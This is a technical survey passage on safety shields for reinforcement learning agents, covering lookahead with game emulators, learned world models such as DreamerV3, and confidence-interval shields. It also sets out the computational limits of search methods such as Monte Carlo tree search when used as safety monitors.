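Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these calculations for horizons from 10 to 29 steps. Up to a horizon of 17, the slowest took less than a second. At 20, the average was under a second and the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. They suggest that this could still suit a factory, where a robot's task may take minutes.

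The length of the snakes had little effect on these times, although the number of possible positions grows exponentially with length, because the shield examines only the positions the snakes could reach from where they are. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game, with a horizon of only 10.

With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

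A larger experiment used a neural network and a reward that encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, which meant taking risks. The shield blocked any action whose lowest risk was above a set limit, and some agents received a penalty during training for each blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
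|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a limit of 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a limit of 0.01, plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a limit of 0.5, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all four agents won about equally often, and none lost through a collision. In tests without a shield, the agents trained with one did much worse than the agent trained without one. Penalties for blocked actions helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties apply to actions taken some time before the collision, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what to avoid.

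A strict limit can also make the agent lose games. In an experiment with a more cautious agent, the 1% limit sometimes kept the snake away from an apple because of a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

### Choosing among the safe actions

The two shields above use search to find out which actions are safe, and search can also help choose among the safe actions. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use it this way in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, for agents that move between a limited number of positions, such as the cells of a grid. Banerjee and colleagues' planner has the same purpose.

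Dyna-Q is a simple learning algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state. It also records where each action led and what reward followed, and practises using these records as a simulator. If the environment changes after training, the table is out of date, and the agent may head for a passage that has closed. A basic shield that replaces the unsafe move with "stop" leaves the agent stuck there.

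The predictive shield simulates the agent's policy for *N* steps ahead. If the policy stays safe, the shield does nothing. Otherwise, it makes a temporary copy of the table for the states nearby and trains the copy in the simulator, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one, so that the copy reflects what the agent can achieve while the shield is active. The agent then takes the best action according to the copy, apart from an occasional random choice that helps it escape loops. A final check replaces the action if it is unsafe.

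Safety here comes from the final check, which compares each action with a set of safe states that the designer has to supply. A longer horizon *N* improves only the route, not safety. *N* can be small because the copied table already contains estimates of the return from the states at the edge of the search.

Jin and colleagues trained an agent in gridworlds of 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 cells and then changed the layout. In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The unshielded agent crashed in both. The table gives the average length of the other agents' routes as a multiple of the shortest possible route, followed by the computing time per step.

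| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained in the new layout | 1.000 (0.72 s) | 1.354 (0.73 s) |
| Basic shield that stops | Never arrives | 1.000 (0.75 s) |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 0 | Never arrives | 1.073 (0.86 s) |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 1 | 1.062 (1.15 s) | 1.058 (0.94 s) |
| Predictive shield, *N* = 2 | 1.046 (1.76 s) | 1.050 (0.97 s) |

A single extra step of prediction got the agent past the new obstacles. Predicting two steps instead of one shortened the route by less than 2% and took about 50% more time per step. At the gate, the basic shield did best, but only because waiting happened to be the right choice. If the gate had stayed shut until step seven or later, the agent should have gone round, but the basic shield would have kept it waiting. Retraining gave a poor route because the agent learned to avoid a gate that would soon open. The predictive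 shield discards its temporary table after each step, so the agent returned to its old route as soon as the gate opened.

These tests are small, and the method assumes that obstacles stay still during the simulated steps. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle able to move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. That is more than half of their larger grid, and a shield that ruled out all of those cells would leave the agent little room to move.

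### What an exact simulator provides and what it requires

With an exact simulator, the monitor's predictions are as reliable at the last step of the horizon as at the first. If a bounded-prescience shield finds a safe path in a deterministic game, at least *H* safe steps are available. Another *H* safe steps are not guaranteed after the agent moves, because the shield, unlike model predictive shielding, does not require the path to end in a safe resting state.

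The monitor must also be able to save a state and restart from it. A game emulator allows this, but a physical robot does not, so its monitor needs a separate simulator that starts from the sensor readings. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out that a simulator may be available for training yet need too much computation to run alongside the agent afterwards.

Search cannot correct a wrong label. If the labelling program fails to detect an overheated gun from the pixels, the shield will approve paths that lead to one, however many paths it checks. The program must also be fast, because it runs on every state the search visits. Atari's simple graphics made real-time labelling possible.

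Randomness makes search harder. The Atari results come from games in which nothing random happened after the start. Experimenters often add randomness to these games, for example by repeating each action for three, four or five frames with equal probability. A monitor can still enumerate the outcomes, but with three possible results for each of the 18 actions, a five-step search has up to 54⁵, or about 459 million, paths instead of 1.9 million. A copy of the game may also leave out the state of the random-number generator, as happens with a copying function described in the documentation that JuliaHub hosts for one version of the emulator. A simulated future can then differ from the real one even when the agent takes the same actions.

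If the designer knows the probabilities, the monitor can calculate a risk and compare it with a limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone delivering a package in a grid where the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly round the buildings. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between them, slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. The agents with these two limits also learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent or the zero-risk one.

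Outside games, designers rarely have such a model ready to use. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that computes a shield before training and connects it to standard training programs. They consider writing the environment model the main remaining obstacle, because it takes considerable effort and knowledge of a specialised language. Their software writes the model automatically, but only for one kind of grid world, and it lists every state, which restricts it to small problems.

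## How does a monitor look ahead with a learned model?

When no simulator or written model of the environment is available, a monitor can use a world model, which learns from recorded experience to predict the next state. The monitor simulates possible futures in the world model as it would in a game emulator, but the world model's predictions can be wrong, and they usually get less accurate the further ahead they reach.

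*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* introduced a monitor of this kind, called latent shielding, in 2021. Such monitors work without a description of how one state leads to another, but someone must still label real states as safe or unsafe while the model is learning.

### Training a world model

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. Most are irrelevant to what happens next. A world model therefore compresses each image into a much smaller description, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image.

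Goodall and Belardinelli use a world model called DreamerV3, whose latent state has two parts. One is a memory *hₜ* of what has happened so far. The other is a code *zₜ* made up of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. Four operations take place at every step of training:

1. A network updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action.
2. A predictor uses the memory alone to estimate what the new code will be.
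3. An encoder computes the new code from the memory and the image that actually arrived.
4. Other networks use the memory and the code to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode ends.

The model is trained on sequences from the agent's past. Training improves the reconstructions, so that the code keeps the useful information in the image, and reduces the difference between the predicted code and the encoded one. Once the two are close, the model can run without images. A policy chooses an action in the current latent state, the model predicts the next latent state, and these steps repeat to produce a rollout of latent states.

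DreamerV3 already trains its agent on such rollouts, each 15 steps long. A monitor can therefore use a model that exists anyway.

### From latent shielding to approximate model-based shielding

Latent shielding rolls out the agent's policy in a learned world model before the agent acts. A learned classifier labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe, and the monitor uses these labels to estimate how likely the action is to lead to a violation. It looks 15 steps ahead, compared with five for the shield that Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues built with a game emulator. The monitor can run while the agent is still training.

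Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, replaced the classifier with a network that predicts a cost for each state. They also trained a separate policy to take over in danger, and added safety critics, which are networks that estimate future cost without simulating it. Latent shielding had punished the agent for unsafe proposals and had phased the shield in on a schedule, and the new method needed neither. Later that year they developed it into approximate model-based shielding, which works as follows:

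1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The monitor simulates that action in the world model and lets the agent's own policy choose the following actions, up to *H* steps. It does this *m* times. The rollouts differ because the policy and the model both involve chance.
3. The cost predictor estimates a cost for each simulated state. In training, a violation costs *C* and a safe state costs 0.
4. A safety critic estimates the cost that would follow after the last simulated state, and the monitor adds this to the total.
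5. A rollout counts as safe if its total discounted cost is below *γᵀ⁻¹C*, which is the cost of a single violation at step *T*.
6. If the share of safe rollouts is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action.

Here Δ is the tolerated risk and ε is a margin for errors in the estimate. The safe policy learns in the same world model as the agent, but it learns only to minimise cost, ignoring reward. A designer who already has a reliable fallback, such as braking in a car, can use it instead of the learned policy.

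The published settings are *H* = 15, *T* = 30, *m* = 512, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09. The share of safe rollouts must therefore reach 0.99, so at least 507 of the 512 must be safe. The monitor estimates policy risk, because the agent's own policy chooses the simulated actions. If the robot beside the conveyor belt would stay on in 30% of cases, about 154 of its 512 rollouts would end in a fall, and the monitor would reject the step onto the belt. If the robot would stay on only once in 1,000 trips, an average of one rollout in every two batches of 512 would end in a fall, and the monitor would allow the step.

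The margin makes the monitor much stricter than a tolerated risk of 10% suggests. Even with a perfect model, it would approve an action with a true risk of 2% only about 6% of the time. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a designer could subtract the margin instead of adding it. The required share would then be 0.81, or 415 rollouts out of 512, and the monitor would nearly always approve an action with a 15% risk. They chose to add the margin, accepting false alarms rather than missed dangers.

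### How many rollouts, and how good a model?

The first of their two bounds applies when the monitor samples from the true dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk is within ε of the real one if

*m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*

The number of rollouts the monitor needs follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, the monitor needs 328 rollouts. This number does not depend on how many states the environment has or how long the rollouts are.

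With a learned model, some of the error comes from the model itself. The second bound gives half of ε to sampling and half to the model, which raises the number of rollouts to

*m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²*

or 1,309 at the same settings. The model must also be accurate enough at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli measure its error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any event. Over *n* steps, they require this distance to be at most ε/*n* in every state. For 30 steps that is 0.09/30, or 0.003.

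This allowance seems to be twice as large as it should be. The proof in their appendix concludes that a per-step error of α adds up to at most α*n*/2. If every step carries a 0.3% chance of a crash and the model misses this completely, the real chance of a crash over 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6%, but the proof's bound on the model's error is only 4.5%. With an allowance of ε/(2*n*), or 0.0015 per step, the missed risk would be 4.4%, which is within that bound. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a different measure of error, and its condition is equivalent to the stricter allowance of ε/(2*n*).

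The experiments used 512 rollouts, which satisfies the first bound but not the second. According to the appendix, more than 512 rollouts are enough under a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety, but the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality still gives 1,138. A smaller sample can be enough if the model is more accurate. With 512 rollouts, the sampling error stays below about 0.072 with 99% confidence, which leaves 0.018 of the margin for the model's error, or 0.0006 per step.

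Learning a model this accurate takes a lot of data. For environments with a limited number of states, Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many times the agent must try each action in a state to keep the model's error there below α. In a gridworld with four actions and four possible next states, their formula gives about 14 million tries per action for α = 0.003 and δ = 0.01. The formula is conservative, so fewer tries would probably be enough, but their Atari agents took only 10 million actions in total.

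No comparable formula exists for a neural network that works from images. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the error in predicting real states is at most the error in predicting latent states, provided that the latent state keeps all the relevant information about the past. DreamerV3's training reduces the error in predicting latent states, but only on average over the recorded data, whereas the bound requires a small error in every state.

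### Results on Atari games

In the Atari experiments, from 2023, each agent trained once on each game for 10 million actions, a fifth of the usual length. The safety rules came from the set that Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues wrote. In *KungFuMaster*, for example, the agent must not lose energy or a life, and in *Enduro* it must not crash its car. The table shows the number of violations during training. The agent in the third column had no shield but received an automatically adjusted penalty for violations. Rainbow, an older method, uses no world model and received no safety information.

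| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with penalty | DreamerV3 with shield | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 24,019 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | Did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 108,000 |
| *KungFuMaster* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 612,762 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 67,101 |

The shield reduced violations in all five games, but by different amounts. In *KungFuMaster* they fell by 97%, from one in every 23 actions to one in every 914. In *Enduro* they fell by only 21%, and Rainbow, which had no protection, had fewer violations. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this, but suggested that DreamerV3 may be less suited to that game. Each game had only a single run, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

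Making the agents safer did not lower their scores. The best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550 in *Seaquest* and from 14,738 to 44,467 in *Assault*, and it hardly changed in *Double Dunk* and *Enduro*. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the choice of games, in which avoiding violations also helps the player score.

Thousands of violations remained even in the best case, partly because the counts cover all of training. The world model, the critics and the safe policy all start untrained, so the shield offers little protection at first. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that recorded data or expert demonstrations could give the model a head start, but they did not test this.

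### When the shield and the agent want different things

In many tasks the most rewarding route is not the safest. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on three such tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated vehicles have to reach one goal after another while avoiding hazards. The original shield gave erratic results. They suspect that the agent kept proposing the shortest route through a hazard while the safe policy kept braking, and neither prevailed. Banerjee and colleagues described a similar loop with a fallback policy that only brakes.

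To fix this, the program also gave the agent some safety information. During training, it subtracted the expected future cost from the agent's expected return, so the agent learned to propose safer routes. The table compares this version with an unshielded DreamerV3 agent that had only an adjustable penalty. Figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Violations, penalty only | Violations, with shield | Return, penalty only | Return, with shield |
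|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle, hazard areas | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Simple vehicle, larger area with breakable vases | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Car with two driven wheels, hazard areas | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

Violations fell by 43% to 63%, but the return fell too. In a run ten times as long on the first task, the shielded agent with the simple cost term became unstable, while two more elaborate versions stayed stable. One of them reduces the influence of simulated rollouts that contain a violation, so that the agent does not learn from reward it could earn only by breaking a rule.

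These results complicate one advantage of shields, that they work with any policy. The safety check does not depend on how the agent was trained, but in Safety Gym the combined system worked well only after the agent's training had changed.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Each step of a rollout starts from the state the model predicted at the previous step. If that state is slightly wrong, the next prediction carries that error forward and adds its own, which is known as compounding error. Goodall and Belardinelli use a standard result to bound this error. If the model's error is at most α at every step, the predicted distribution of states after *t* steps differs from the true one by at most α*t*.

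| Error per step | Limit after 15 steps | Limit after 30 steps | Limit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2.25% | 4.5% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 4.5% | 9% | 30% |
| 1% | 15% | 30% | 100% |

These are worst cases, because many errors have no effect on safety and some cancel out. But the limit holds only if the model is equally accurate in every state, including states it has predicted by mistake. For example, a small error might place a simulated car half inside a wall. The model has no training data for such a state, so its next prediction could be wrong by far more than α.

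This makes a monitor's predictions least reliable at the end of the rollout, where a delayed harm would appear. Designers of learned models therefore keep rollouts short. DreamerV3's rollouts are limited to 15 steps, a compromise to keep compounding errors from spoiling the agent's training.

### Why the model is weakest in dangerous states

A world model learns from the agent's past experience, and a competent agent is rarely in danger. Suppose the belt robot stays on the belt and falls once in 1,000 trips. After 10,000 trips, its records contain about 10 falls. Training minimises the average error, and a model that ignored the falls would still predict 99.9% of trips correctly, even though the monitor needs it to predict the falls.

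More training does not necessarily help, because the agent has fewer accidents to learn from as it improves, and a good shield prevents most of the rest. In the Atari experiments, the store of past experience held at most a million steps, a tenth of the run, so early accidents could drop out of the data.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their condition on the model's error may hold only if the agent has explored the whole environment well. They add that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. This weaker condition is not much easier to meet, since the agent is supposed to avoid those states.

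When a learned model misses a hazard, the error tends to correct itself, because the monitor lets the agent through and the resulting accident becomes training data. A prediction of a hazard that does not exist tends to persist, because the monitor keeps the agent away and no data arrive to show that the prediction was wrong. Brorholt and colleagues observed this second problem with shields built from estimated probabilities. A cautious shield could close off large parts of the environment, because it treated actions it had little data on like actions known to be dangerous. They therefore had the agent take random actions 5% of the time, which the shield did not restrict. Without this exception, the agent generally stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. The exception also leaves the random actions unprotected during training.

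### Extending short rollouts with safety critics

A monitor can limit compounding error by stopping the rollout early and estimating the rest. In approximate model-based shielding, the safety critic estimates the discounted cost that would follow from the last simulated state under the agent's policy. This extends the check from 15 steps to 30 without further simulation. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the benefit with a robot that can see two squares ahead and a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. The search does not reach the acid, but a critic can learn that the belt itself has a high cost.

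The critic estimates an average cost, so the monitor can miss violations that are likely enough to matter but far from certain. With *C* = 10, *T* = 30 and the discount factor of 0.997 used in the experiments, a rollout counts as unsafe only if its total cost reaches about 9.2. Suppose the rollouts for stepping onto the belt stop when the robot reaches the gap, where it has a 30% chance of staying on and causing a violation. The expected cost is then only about 3, so even with a perfect critic, the monitor would count all 512 rollouts as safe.

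If the rollouts are one move longer, about 30% of them end with the robot between the rails, where the critic estimates a cost of 9.9 because the fall is certain. The monitor counts these rollouts as unsafe and rejects the action. A critic can therefore replace the part of a rollout that comes after harm has become almost inevitable, but the rollout has to cover the choices and chance events that lead to that point.

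Each rollout uses two critics and takes the lower of their estimates. Learned critics often overestimate costs, so taking the lower estimate reduces false alarms, but it also makes the monitor more likely to miss a danger that only one critic detects. The critics learn from the same experience as the world model, so they too have little data on rare accidents. Some monitors skip rollouts and use only a critic.

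### Treating uncertainty as a warning

A monitor can also estimate how uncertain its model's predictions are and be more cautious where uncertainty is high. One method is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions, which usually agree about familiar situations and differ about unfamiliar ones. Goodall and Belardinelli describe such ensembles as a principled way to measure uncertainty, along with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a margin of error with each prediction. Their own shield uses a single world model.

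Latent safety filters, which robotics researchers developed in 2025, apply this idea to latent states. They treat high uncertainty as a hazard, so a filter can steer a robot away from an unfamiliar situation even if the predicted future contains no violation. The method depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make the estimate too low.

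### Shields built on confidence intervals

For small environments, a monitor can put limits on its uncertainty by counting. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of recorded data. They assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. For every such transition, they estimate the probability from the data and add a margin on both sides of

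*√( ln(2/δₜ) / (2N) )*

where *N* is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state, and *δₜ* is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true value. The shield then calculates the risk of each action with the least favourable probabilities inside the intervals.

Suppose an action leads either to a crash or to permanent safety, and it led to a crash in 5% of cases in the data. The limit on risk is 20%, and *δₜ* is 0.001.

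| Times the action appears in the data | Margin | Worst-case risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.195 | 24.5% | Blocked |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 11.2% | Allowed |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 6.9% | Allowed |

If the action is not in the data, the interval runs from almost 0 to 1, and the shield blocks the action because it might lead to a crash. A neural world model has no such default and may predict a safe outcome with high confidence for something absent from its training data.

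In the experiments, the intervals are built so that, with at least 90% confidence, all of them contain the true probabilities. If they do, and if every state has an action that meets the risk limit, every action the shield allows truly meets the limit, as long as the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Like the other shields that evaluate each state separately, this one does not count risks that the agent has already taken.

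Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with two existing algorithms that use recorded data to improve on an earlier policy. They ran each of four test problems 1,000 times for each amount of data. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with plenty of data the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well. On the largest problem, a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run, whatever the amount of data.

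With little data, the shield could also be too cautious to be useful. In a task where the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, the shielded agent avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. Because the risk limit was fixed, the shield allowed more actions as additional data narrowed the intervals, and in some tasks the original policy performed worse under the shield than it had with less data.

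Brorholt and colleagues use similar intervals while the agent is still learning, and recalculate the shield every 1,000 episodes. Their default intervals are narrower and adapt faster, but carry no guarantee for a limited amount of data. Because the shield calculates probabilities directly instead of sampling rollouts, it can look 100 steps ahead or more. The table shows how the horizon affected the final agent in two of their five environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping, then follows that road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in.

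| Horizon | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, the risk disappeared only when the horizon reached 100 steps. In the gravity task, safety improved gradually and the reward fell almost to nothing. The intervals may cause some of this loss of reward, because the shield uses the worst case at every step and a longer horizon has more steps.

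Assuming worst-case probabilities did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another plane, agents often did better with an "optimistic" shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in each interval. There was more data on the route the agent found first, so that route had narrower intervals and a lower worst-case risk than unexplored ones. The cautious shield therefore kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. Updating the shield more often made this worse. When it was updated every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final agent's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000.

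Both methods depend on the designer's list of possible transitions. If the list leaves out the one that leads to a crash, no amount of data will make the interval cover it. Both also need a list of states, so that the monitor can count what happened in each. A robot that has only camera images rarely sees the same image twice, so its monitor can't build up counts unless someone first groups the images into states.

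## How much computation does lookahead need, and does more search always help?

A monitor has to decide whether an action is safe before the agent takes it, so the computation needed for lookahead limits how far ahead it can search. More computation usually improves the decision. But some search algorithms, including the one that the best Go programs use, can miss a disaster even with a very large amount of computation, and in some artificial games a long search chooses worse moves than a short one.

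### What each method costs

Let *b* be the number of actions available at each step and *H* the horizon. In a deterministic environment, full enumeration simulates all *bᴴ* action sequences. Policy rollouts simulate *m* continuations of *H* steps each, for a total of *m × H* steps. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) introduced sparse sampling, which builds a tree by trying every action in each state, as enumeration does, but samples only *C* outcomes of each action. The tree ends in *(bC)ᴴ* states.

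The table applies these formulas to the robot beside the conveyor belt, which has four actions. For the two trees, it counts only the last layer, which contains most of the simulated steps.

| Method | Formula | Horizon of 6 | Horizon of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | *bᴴ* | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Policy rollouts, *m* = 512 | *m × H* | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Sparse sampling, *C* = 3 | *(bC)ᴴ* | 3 million | 8.9 trillion |

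Doubling the horizon doubles the computation needed for rollouts and squares the size of the search trees. Rollouts need less computation because they estimate only policy risk, and the number needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the horizon. They are a poor way to check whether harm is avoidable, because they can miss an escape that the policy rarely takes. If the robot at the gap would go left to escape only once in 1,000 times, 512 rollouts have about a 40% chance of including that escape.

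Sparse sampling wastes computation on the belt, where trying an action three times gives the same result each time. Kearns and colleagues point out that a program can merge identical states in the same layer, which reduces their method to ordinary enumeration in a world without chance. Merging can save much more when different action sequences lead to the same state. The belt robot has only seven possible positions (beside the belt, five on it, and fallen), so each layer needs at most 7 × 4 simulated steps, and six layers need at most 168.

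Sparse sampling is useful when chance creates too many outcomes to list. Suppose the belt's speed varied so much that each action could lead to any of 1,000 positions. Full enumeration would end in 4,000⁶ states, or about 4 × 10²¹. Sparse sampling with *C* = 3 would end in about 3 million, even if each action could lead to a million positions.

Kearns and colleagues prove that the tree leads to a near-optimal action if *C* and *H* are large enough, however many states the world has. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, their formulas give an *H* of 101 and a *C* of about 9 trillion, which means more than 10¹³⁰⁰ calls to the simulator. A designer would have to choose far smaller values and give up the guarantee. A small *C* is also riskier for a monitor than for a planner. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a crash and *C* is 3,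 the samples will contain no crash 97% of the time. Missing it barely affects an estimate of average reward, but the crash may be the only thing the monitor needs to find.

Kearns and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with access only to a simulator needs exponentially many calls on some problems. Their example is a tree in which each state has two actions and one randomly chosen final state holds the whole reward. The earlier states don't indicate where the reward is, so an algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls to find it at horizon H. If that final state is the only escape from a disaster, an avoidability check has the same problem and would need about a billion calls at a horizon of 30. A monitor can do better only with extra information, such as the agent's policy, which rollouts use, or a fallback policy, which lets model predictive shielding simulate just one path.

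### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort unevenly, simulating promising branches more often than others. The most common version is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe its steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the present state and moves down the tree. In each state *s* it takes the action *a* with the highest value of *Q(s, a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) )*. Here *Q(s, a)* is the average result of that action so far, *n(s)* counts the visits to the state, *n(s, a)* counts how often the program has tried the action there, and *c* is a constant.
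2. Evaluation. When the program reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it estimates the state's value. It can play on at random to the end, apply a hand-written formula or ask a neural network. If the game is over, it uses the true result. It then adds the state to the tree.
3. Backup. The program adds one visit to every state on the path and updates each average with the new result.
4. Repetition. It goes back to the start until its budget runs out, and then chooses the action with the highest average.

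The square root in the selection formula is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a state 100 times and *c* is 1. An action with an average of 0.9 after 80 tries scores 0.9 + 0.24, or 1.14. An action with an average of 0.5 after 10 tries scores 0.5 + 0.68, or 1.18, so the program tries the second action next. A larger *c* spreads the visits more evenly across actions.

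AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, and its successors use a different bonus, *c · P(a) · √n(s) / (n(s, a) + 1)*, where *P(a)* is the probability a policy network assigns to the action. The search therefore begins with the moves to which the network assigns high probability.

### Why a monitor needs its own backup rule

A monitor that uses unchanged UCT cannot judge an action's risk from its average value, because that average depends on which branches the search visited and how often.

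A search three moves deep with four actions per move ends in 64 states. If the search visits each state once and one is a disaster, the disaster adds 1/64, or 1.6%, to the average risk. A monitor with a risk limit of 10% would allow the action. That may be the right decision if the agent chooses at random, but an agent that consistently chooses the moves leading to the disaster will reach it every time.

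UCT also visits some branches too rarely, even though the agent may still take them. Suppose the monitor searches for safe futures after the robot steps onto the belt. At the gap, going left is safe and the other three actions lead to the fall. After one visit to each action, the average risk is 0.75. As the search continues, more of the visits go to the left. With *c* = 1 and 1,000 visits, each fatal action gets only about six, and the average risk falls to about 0.02. The true policy risk is 0.3, because the robot would stay on the belt in 30% of cases. More search therefore improves the estimate at first, but eventually makes it far too low.

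The table compares this average with three other ways of combining the risks at the gap.

| Backup rule | Risk of stepping on | Assumption about the robot at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average over visits | 0.75 after 4 visits, 0.02 after 1,000 | It chooses as the search does |
| Lowest risk | 0 | It gets off |
| Highest risk | 1 | It stays on |
| Policy-weighted average | 0.3 | It follows its own policy |

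With the policy-weighted rule, the designer can decide separately where to search and how much each result counts. The search can visit a suspicious branch hundreds of times to estimate how dangerous it is, and the monitor then multiplies that estimate by the probability that the agent would enter the branch.

Averages over visits also change slowly. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate how many visits a search needs to correct an early mistake. By the same arithmetic, if the first 1,000 visits to a branch end safely and the search then finds a disaster it can reach every time, it needs 112 more visits before the average risk passes 10%. If the budget runs out first, the monitor allows the action even though the search has found the disaster.

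Taking the lowest or highest risk removes this delay because one result can change the verdict at once, but so can one wrong label. Suppose 64 final states are all unsafe, and a learned classifier wrongly labels each one safe with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. There is then a 47% chance that it labels at least one safe, in which case an avoidability check would report an escape that does not exist. With 256 final states, the chance is 92%. Ramanujan and colleagues also call this kind of rule brittle, and they leave finding a better one to later work.

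Programs built for games may contain other features that hide harm. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (Soemers, Sironi and colleagues, 2016) describes one called loss avoidance. When a simulated game ends in a loss, the program tries the alternatives to the last action and records only the best result. This suits games in which the player can usually dodge at the last moment, such as one about guiding a frog across a road. Loss avoidance and seven other changes together raised the win rate across 60 video games from 31.0% to 48.4%. In a monitor, loss avoidance would delete many of the losses that the monitor is supposed to count.

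### Dangers that a search finds late

Chess offers evidence of how often a shallow search misses danger. A trap is a position from which the opponent can force a win in a few moves. Ramanujan and colleagues also define a "soft trap", from which the opponent can force a large advantage. They exhaustively searched every position in 50 complete grandmaster games, once to depth two and once to depth eight. In 52% of the games, the two searches disagreed strongly about the value of the best move in at least one position. In one example, Black's king was in check and the shallow search moved it to the corner, which let White trap a rook by advancing a pawn. The deeper search found a pawn move that prevented this.

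In chess, UCT with 50,000 iterations and the evaluation formula of an established chess program played only about as well as a depth-two exhaustive search. Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the formula was not the main problem, and that chess is harder for this kind of search than Go. When they removed all chess knowledge from both sides, UCT scored 94% against a depth-four exhaustive search that used a similar amount of computation.

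A study measured the effect of delay in artificial games 20 moves long. One opening move let the first player force a win. The other looked better on average but let the opponent force a win. When early samples favoured the wrong move, UCT took 148 iterations to settle on the right one if the opponent's winning moves came early in the game, 610 if they came in the middle, and 3,800 if they came near the end.

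Part of this difficulty comes from having an opponent. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that in a one-player game, the number of critical choices matters but their depth does not. When several actions are equally good, the search can pick one and stick to it, whereas an opponent would keep forcing it into new branches. This helps a monitor that is looking for a single escape, but it does not help with policy risk, because the agent chooses the later actions and may enter any branch.

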